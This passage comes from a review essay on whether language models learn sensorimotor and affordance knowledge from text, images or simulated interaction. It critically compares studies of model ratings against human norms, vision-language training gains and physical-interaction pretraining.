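On sight, touch and the hand or arm, the scales that matter for handling objects, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with each other. The gap in its motor ratings therefore came mostly from other parts of the body. Individual ratings are noisy, and a model that gives something like an average answer will match a typical person better than another individual does, so this agreement doesn't make GPT-4 better than people at judging touch. In a check against separate ratings of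 grasping, GPT-4's correlation with people was .88.

Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may write less about movement than about how things look, so text contains less information about it. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because the score would be low in either case.

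### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, matched human ratings better than the older GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained on text alone. But the newer models also differed in size, training text and later training. Xu, Peng and colleagues could not separate these factors directly, so they compared the improvement across rating scales. If images caused the improvement, it should be largest on the scales most closely related to sight.

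The researchers measured how closely each of the 18 scales was related to sight by correlating people's ratings on that scale with their ratings for sight. The correlation was .69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and close to zero for taste. A scale's correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

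The pattern is consistent with images helping, but a better text-only model could produce it too. Concreteness was one of the large improvements, with the correlation rising from .71 to .93, but people can usually judge from text whether a word names a physical thing. Pleasantness has little to do with sight, but GPT-3.5 had already reached .90 on it, which left less room for improvement. Xu, Peng and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they count as further evidence that language models have trouble with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text without images, so its result is also evidence that a model can do about as well as GPT-4 without them.

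PaLM returned no ratings for several of the word lists, and its motor ratings had almost no relation to people's. It may have had trouble with the rating task itself, so some of the lowest scores may have had little to do with the senses.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of this problem in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated at −.08 with people's own ratings. A model that can describe a photograph surely has some information about which things people see, so a low score on this scale is poor evidence that a model lacks it.

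Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by training it further on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words. On 1,572 other words, the score from representational similarity analysis rose from .19 to .72. The correlation with people's ratings was above .8 on 7 of the 11 scales, but only .56 for taste. When they used Dutch ratings instead, the score on English words still rose to .58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's score for movement also rose, from .11 to .35.

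Wu and colleagues see this as steering the model towards more embodied patterns. A simpler explanation is that the model learned how people use the scales and applied this to information it already had. It could not have rated the new words well without some information about what they shared with the old ones. Training on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less, and on 5 of the 11 scales the ratings did not improve. This also suggests that the model mainly needed to learn the rating task.

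However, the information may have been fairly crude, as with the classifiers trained on feature norms. A model that learns that tools get high ratings for involving the hand will give "chisel" a suitably high rating without any information about how people hold one. GPT-4o-mini had learned from images as well as text.

### Human-like structure from predicting text

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a far more favourable conclusion about text in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and supplies the word. Their main model, Llama 3 70B, was trained only on text. It produced the exact word for about 80% of the objects when given one example, and about 89% when given 24.

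They then took the model's vector after it had processed each description and measured the distances between objects. Once the prompt contained enough examples, the distances hardly depended on them. The distances obtained with 24 examples correlated at .97 with those obtained with 120. Among 67 open models, those that did better at the task also tended to have more similar distances.

The vectors matched people's judgements better than older embeddings did. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation with those ratings was .78, compared with .46 for fastText. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the one that differed most from the other two. The model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for fastText and 33% for guessing.

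Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language without contact with the world. This finding is compatible with low scores on movement, because the researchers mostly tested overall similarity. The match was much weaker in the picture test, which is more demanding because people could use colour and shape as well as category. The descriptions also gave the model some help, since a vector formed after reading what an object is and does contains information from the description as well as from training.

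### Do different tasks give the same answer?

If a person thinks a hammer is more like an axe than a saw, this should show up whether they rate the pairs, choose between them or list the features of each object. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether people and models are consistent in this way, using 15 tools, including a hammer, an anvil and an oilcan, and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

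The human data came from three tasks. Belgian students had listed features of things, in Dutch, and raters had checked which features applied to which things. Eighteen Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and ten others rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. Suresh and colleagues mapped the results of each task, placing similar things close together. They then rotated and resized one map to fit another, and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances the other accounted for. GPT-3 did the same three tasks in English.

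| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and pair ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and pair ratings | 72% | under 50% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use a common core of knowledge in all three tasks, while GPT-3 may have no such core because it computes each word's vector from the surrounding text. They add that the difference is unsurprising because models lack much of what people learn through the senses.

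The problem seems to lie mainly with one task, rating pairs. GPT-3's features and choices agreed with each other as well as people's choices and pair ratings did, and its feature map accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in the three human maps. Its pair ratings matched neither the human maps nor its own other maps. Asking for a number from 1 to 7 may be a poor way to find out what GPT-3 had learned, as it seems to have been with GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers let some of the models reason before answering, the maps became more like people's, but the models were still much less consistent than people.

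The high agreement among people may also be due largely to which words were tested. The maps from the choices and the pair ratings showed a wide gap between tools and reptiles but little detail within each group. Any two tasks that separate tools from reptiles will produce maps that match fairly well. A test with only tools would better show whether people and models give consistent answers about how a chisel relates to a screwdriver.

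Llama 3's stable distances are compatible with this result, because Xu, Zhang and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt but kept the same task. More recent models still give different results on different tasks, at least for abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales such as colour, touch and emotion, the best had an average correlation of .76 with people, against an estimated maximum of .89. But none exceeded .37 when the models listed whatever came to mind for words such as "justice" and the researchers compared the kinds of properties in the lists. The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states.

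Here the newer models did better with numerical scales than with open questions, while GPT-3 had done worst with a scale. So no single task reliably measures what a model has learned about a word.

### What matching ratings would show

Even if a model matched human ratings perfectly on all 11 Lancaster scales, it would be unclear whether it could tell a hammer from a screwdriver. People see, touch and grip both, so the two probably have similar ratings.

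Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), make a similar objection to an older theory. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales such as fast to slow and happy to sad, and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for much of the variation. Lake and Murphy reply that someone could know a word's position on all three to three decimal places and still not know whether it was a noun or a verb. They accept that language models capture similarity between words fairly well, but they think a theory of word meaning has to explain what people do with words. They list five things it should support:

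1. Describing a scene that is present, or understanding a description of one, as in "That knife is in the wrong place."
2. Choosing words to express a desire, goal or plan, as when someone asks for a knife to cut the butter.
3. Responding properly to instructions, such as "Pick up the knife carefully."
4. Producing and understanding new combinations of words, such as "apartment dog".
5. Changing one's beliefs because of what someone says, for example after learning that umbrellas fail in winds over 18 knots.

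Ratings don't directly test whether a model connects an object's parts to their uses. A listener who hears "I got the knife, but the handle was broken" should conclude that the knife will be awkward to use and may still cut someone. That requires connecting the handle to holding and the blade to cutting, but a high hand rating for "knife" shows only that hands are involved.

Lake and Murphy were writing about models such as BERT and GPT-2, and some of their criticisms are out of date. A text-only model can now take written tests of the fourth and fifth requirements, and of the third when the response is in words. GPT-4o's success in choosing substitute tools also involved some of the knowledge they have in mind, though it had trained on images. The first requirement is still a problem for a text-only model. The model must be able to use its representations to describe the world once someone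 connects a camera, though Lake and Murphy do not require the camera itself. They also did not think that adding pictures would be enough. An image-recognition model labelled ordinary umbrellas correctly but did not apply the word to photographs of animals sheltering under leaves.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning requires a link to things. They were answering Bender and Koller, who had imagined an octopus that had never seen the islands described in its messages. On their view, a concept gets its meaning largely from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which people don't learn by perceiving examples. A model can learn the relations among such concepts from text.

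Piantadosi and Hill argue that to tell whether a model has meanings, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other, and that its design, training data and training task are not enough to go on. If they are right, Llama 3 never having seen a hammer does not settle whether it has a meaning for "hammer", and the distances between its vectors are relevant evidence. But distances are only a small part of a concept's role. The role of "hammer" also includes the facts that the head is heavy, that the weight makes the blow harder, and that a loose head is dangerous. A model could get all the distances right and still get these facts wrong.

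*Agentic Large Language Models* describes two other replies to those who deny that text-only models can have meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and that models may inherit reference from the same community. Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the question by studying the models' internals, not by thought experiment. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

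The blind participants know that yellow is a colour, that only sight reveals it, and that two bananas probably share it, so they have much of the concept's role. They could not pick out the yellow things on a table by sight, so for colour they would fail Lake and Murphy's first requirement. Yet few people would say they do not understand the word "yellow", which favours Piantadosi and Hill. Harnad could reply that blind people connect "yellow" to many other words they learned through hearing, touch and movement, much as someone who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition.

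## What images and physical interaction add, from 2022

One way to find out what a text-only model misses is to add images or physical interaction to its training and see where it improves. If text leaves out much of how cucumbers look, a model also trained on pictures of them should do better on questions about their colour, but not on questions about grammar. If it does better on everything, it may just be a better model overall, and the improvement wouldn't necessarily show what text leaves out.

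To isolate the effect of images, the two models must be the same size and trained on the same text. Few comparisons come close to meeting these conditions, and Xu, Peng and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, for example, did not. A better method is to train a text-only model further on images. But images usually come with captions, and often with questions and answers, so the second model has also been trained on more text.

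The leading models are of little use for measuring what images add. GPT-4 was trained on images, and the later OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that accept photographs must have been too. But Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, point out that the developers of many closed models have not specified their training data. Outsiders can't tell how many images these models were trained on, or what they would have learned without them. The closest comparisons between training with and without images use smaller, open models.

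### Shapes and colours that a sentence only implies

"The egg was in the skillet" implies a cracked egg, although the sentence doesn't mention the egg's shape. People who have just read such a sentence recognise a picture of the object faster when the picture matches the implied shape. Many psychologists see this as evidence that readers simulate what they read about, as Barsalou proposed.

Jones and Trott (2024), in *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, adapted the test for four vision-language models. Three were versions of CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The fourth, ImageBind, builds on one of those versions. Jones and Trott checked whether the vector for the skillet sentence was closer to the vector for a picture of a cracked egg than to the vector for a picture of an egg in its shell.

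| Implied feature | Example | Sets of items | Models with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | egg in a refrigerator or a skillet | 60 | 3 of 4 |
| Colour | coffee with or without milk | 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Orientation | baseball bat held high or swung | 24 | none |

All four models succeeded when the sentence stated the colour or orientation outright, as in "It was a red traffic light". So they could detect orientation in the pictures but did not infer it from the event.

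*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) added two features that depend on distance, apparent size and loudness. A beer bottle looks larger in your own fridge than at the far end of a counter, and a baby sounds louder in the next crib than down the hall. ImageBind again registered shape and colour, but not orientation, apparent size or loudness. It could match pictures with stated orientations, such as "the nail was horizontal", but it did not connect these statements with sentences that implied them, such as one about hammering a nail into a wall. For size and loudness, it failed at both tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may learn to ignore features that change with the viewer's position, because these seldom help to match a picture with its caption.

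The evidence that images made the difference is weaker for shape. The text-only models GPT-2 and BERT did not place sentences that implied a shape closer to sentences that stated it, but ImageBind's advantage over GPT-2 was not statistically reliable. The test also compared sentences by the cosine between their vectors, the kind of measure on which LSA had done badly. GPT-2's training did not require it to give similar vectors to sentences about the same scene. A fairer test of GPT-2 would have compared the surprisal of "folded" and "outstretched" after a sentence about an eagle in the sky.

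The models did not explain the human results either. People took about 47 milliseconds longer when the picture didn't match. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted some of the variation in reaction times for shape, but the mismatch effect remained after the researchers accounted for those scores.

### The same model with and without images

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. Four of the vision-language models tested had text-only counterparts. The table gives the change in percentage points from the text-only model to the vision-language one.

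| Text-only model | Vision-language model | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | LLaVA 1.6 (Vicuna) | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | LLaVA 1.6 (Mistral) | +4.5 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | Qwen2-VL 72B | +1.7 | +1.3 |

The average gain across all questions was 2.3 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that images gave no clear advantage. The gain was larger for sight (2.7 points) than for the other senses (1.4), as the grounded account predicts, but the result depends heavily on which text-only model is used for comparison. Qwen2-VL 7B was also trained to follow instructions, and compared with the version of Qwen2 7B that had the same kind of training, it scored 5.9 points higher on sight and 3.6 points lower on the other senses.

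The questions are also a poor test of what pictures teach about objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepts images but cannot hear, touch, taste or smell. Yet it got 92% right on questions about those four senses, slightly more than people did (88%), and only 60% on questions about sight, where people got 85%. This is probably because the two groups of questions require different abilities. Answering "Which fruit has the roughest skin?" means comparing familiar things. Many of the sight questions instead involve folding, turning or cutting a shape, such as which way the lower half of a 3 opens, and captioned photographs seldom show this.

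*Grounded Concreteness* (2026) found that image training produced larger gains on questions posed in text. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 77.5% for a smaller pair of models and from 78.8% to 85.5% for a larger pair, and the gap was wider on more concrete questions. This fits the prediction better. But the models in each pair were matched only by family, so their training may have differed in other ways.

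Training on images may improve a model's answers without teaching it anything new about objects. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven vision-language models with their text-only counterparts. The models read descriptions of photographed scenes and answered yes-or-no questions in which a broader word, such as "animal", replaced the name of a thing in the scene, such as "dog". Six of the seven vision-language models did better than their counterparts. But when the researchers asked only whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, and the models in each pair arranged the concepts in nearly the same way internally.

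Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helped the models use category knowledge they already had. They ruled out memorised answers by removing the scene descriptions, after which most of the vision-language models did little better than chance. But vision-language models are often trained on many questions about scenes, and that training might have helped even without the pictures. Training the text-only models on similar questions about written scenes would test this.

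*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) offers more direct evidence that image training affects how models handle text. When the researchers removed a direction associated with vision-language training from the models' internal vectors, the models did worse on spatial problems in text but not on logical ones. But in some models, image training had only strengthened an existing pattern, which may have come from text.

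The most tightly controlled comparisons use very small models. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) trained models on about 10 million words, roughly a child's language input. A model's word embeddings normally start as random numbers, but in one version, each word that labelled parts of pictures started with a vector computed from those parts. The vector for "banana", for example, started as an average over many pictured bananas. The two versions then trained on the same text in the same order. The programs that processed the pictures had been trained without captions, so the pictures added no extra text.

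Scores on grammar did not change consistently, but scores on a test of object properties, where one would expect pictures to help, rose by 1.3 points on average and went up in all nine configurations. On a second test, the model had to rate sentences like "A cucumber is green" above sentences like "A dune is green". In three repeated runs, the version that started from pictures scored 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points higher, and colour improved most.

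But the gain did not clearly come from the words that had pictures. These tend to be common words, and when Bylinina adjusted for frequency, pairs of nouns with and without pictures gained about the same. This may be partly because the model splits words into pieces, and three quarters of the nouns counted as having no pictures contained a piece that had some. Adding artificial pictures for 1,155 more words brought no further gain, but this was a weak test because the new pictures gave the words nearly identical vectors. The benefit also might not survive in a large model, which may read that cucumbers are green often enough to learn this without pictures.

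*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the source of the property test Bylinina adapted, found essentially no benefit from training language models on images after text. The images included 863 hours of video from cameras that young children wore. After training on the video, a BERT model's score on tests of word meaning went from 71.8% to 71.0%. With well-matched captions it stayed at 81.4%, while a GPT-2 model's score fell from 71.8% to 60.3%. The order of training may explain the difference from Bylinina's result, since later training can overwrite what a model has learned from text. Another problem with the video was that what people said seldom matched what the camera showed.

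### What a person could do in a photographed scene

These tests mostly concern what things are like. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested affordances, comparing 18 vision-language models with 2,043 people on 40 previously unpublished photographs. The 15 tasks fell into five groups: general knowledge, affordances, the senses, emotional reactions and predictions about what would happen next. The three affordance tasks were to list what one might do in the scene, tell a blind person how to walk through it, and describe where one could sit.

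Many of these tasks have no single correct answer, so the researchers measured how far each model's answers were from people's. They turned every answer into an embedding and calculated

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L).

Here d is the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the model's answers and people's. L is the distance between one person's answer and the average of other people's answers about the same photograph. U is a typical distance between answers about different photographs. In a hypothetical case where L is 0.3, U is 0.8 and d is 0.4, the model's score is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 0.2. A score of 0 means the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to each other, and a score of 1 means they are as far from people's as answers about different photographs typically are from each other.

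With the instructions that people had received, the models scored about 0.17 on general knowledge, 0.17 higher on affordances and 0.16 higher on the senses. Rewriting the instructions brought the models' answers about the senses closer to people's, but not their answers about affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues also found no reliable improvement on affordances in newer models, the latest from 2025. This is weaker evidence of a standstill than it sounds, because the estimated trend was towards improvement and only just missed statistical significance, and the models had not reliably improved on general knowledge either.

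The researchers then tested six explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long instructions left less room for an answer | Compare the length of instructions across tasks | No reliable difference |
| The models were less certain | Count words such as "maybe" | No more hedging than on other tasks |
| The answers were generic | Count answers closer to the human average than most people's | No more than on general knowledge |
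| The models extracted too little about the layout from the photograph | Replace it with a detailed description of the layout | No better for walking, worse for sitting |
| The models did not place a viewer in the scene | Add "You are standing where the camera is" | A small improvement, mainly for sitting |
| Captions seldom describe affordances | Count words and constructions in captions | Few captions address a person who could act |

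For the last test, they analysed two collections of about 12 million captioned images each. Affordance words, such as "use" and "path", were only slightly rarer there than equally common words for emotions. But the captions hardly ever addressed the reader as "you", compared with WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. People may mention a path through a forest in a caption, but they seldom write that you could walk along it, because anyone looking at the picture can see that. This is another example of reporting bias.

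Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the caption count can explain only part of the gap. The comparison with WikiHow also partly reflects a difference in genre, because instructions address the reader and captions generally don't. Vision-language models also learn from ordinary text, which probably includes plenty of instructions, though without a picture of the place where someone could follow them.

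Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that learning from images and text is not enough for this kind of understanding, and that it may take experience of acting in three dimensions. But they measure how far a model's answers are from typical human answers, and that distance need not reflect what the model knows. A model that guides a blind person safely around the chairs by an unusual route could score worse than one that describes the usual route but gets a turn wrong. Sitting on the altar steps is a real affordance, but if most people mention the chairs, suggesting the steps increases the distance. Unlike *TEXT2AFFORD*, this study had no fixed answers, and nobody judged whether a person could carry out what the models proposed.

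The researchers also checked for differences in style. The models' answers averaged 56 words, compared with 14 for people's, and were more cheerful and repetitive. None of these differences was larger on affordances than on other tasks, so their size does not explain why affordances had the worst results. But the same difference in style may matter more in some tasks than in others. Forty extra words might change a short list of verbs much more than a description of a church.

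One of their checks shows that the scores are hard to interpret. They gave 800 people written descriptions of the layout instead of the photographs, and these people scored 0.18 on directions for walking. All 800 had walked through rooms, so a score of that size can't by itself show a lack of bodily experience. The six newest models, one from each family, averaged 0.16 on walking and sitting when they had the photographs.

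### Learning from simulated pushes and throws

If affordances depend on acting, a model might learn them from watching what happens when something pushes an object. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 39 simulated objects, including balls, bottles, books and mugs. In each simulation, a random force pushed an object along the floor or threw it into the air. Sixty times a second, the program recorded the positions of the object's centre and the eight corners of an imaginary box around it. A small transformer then learned to predict the next positions from the earlier ones.

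The researchers trained the model without labels for what the objects afforded. They then used its internal vectors to train a simple classifier for each of six affordances, and tested the classifiers on objects the model had not seen. For comparison, they used a vision model trained to predict movement from 2D video and an untrained copy of the 3D model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

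| Affordance | Flat video | 3D, untrained | 3D movement | 3D movement and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 59.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 63.7 |
| Roll | 56.0 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| Stack | 58.0 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Contain | 58.2 | 59.3 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Grasp by wrapping the hand round | 62.9 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| Bounce | 73.9 | 76.0 | 82.6 | 79.7 |

The 3D model with pictures beat the video model by 3.4 to 13.0 points. But the untrained model also beat the video model on every affordance, by about half as much on average. Much of the advantage therefore came from receiving exact 3D positions. When an object rolls, the corners of its bounding box go up and down while its centre stays level, and a classifier can detect this even when the model is untrained. Adding pictures to the 3D movement improved three scores and lowered the other three.

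The results for stacking and containing are more interesting because the model never saw one object on top of another or inside it, so it had to learn something about shape from how the objects moved. This is a modest version of working out a new use for an object. But the scores were only around 65%, and some of the test objects closely resembled ones from training.

The model was trained only on random forces acting on one object at a time, so it never chose an action or used one object on another, as someone does when using a hammer to reach something under a sofa. Merullo and colleagues also had no text-only baseline. A language model could probably report that soccer balls roll and that mugs hold things, and might well score above 65% on these objects from their names alone. To find out whether interaction adds anything to text, researchers would need unnamed objects that nobody has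 written about.
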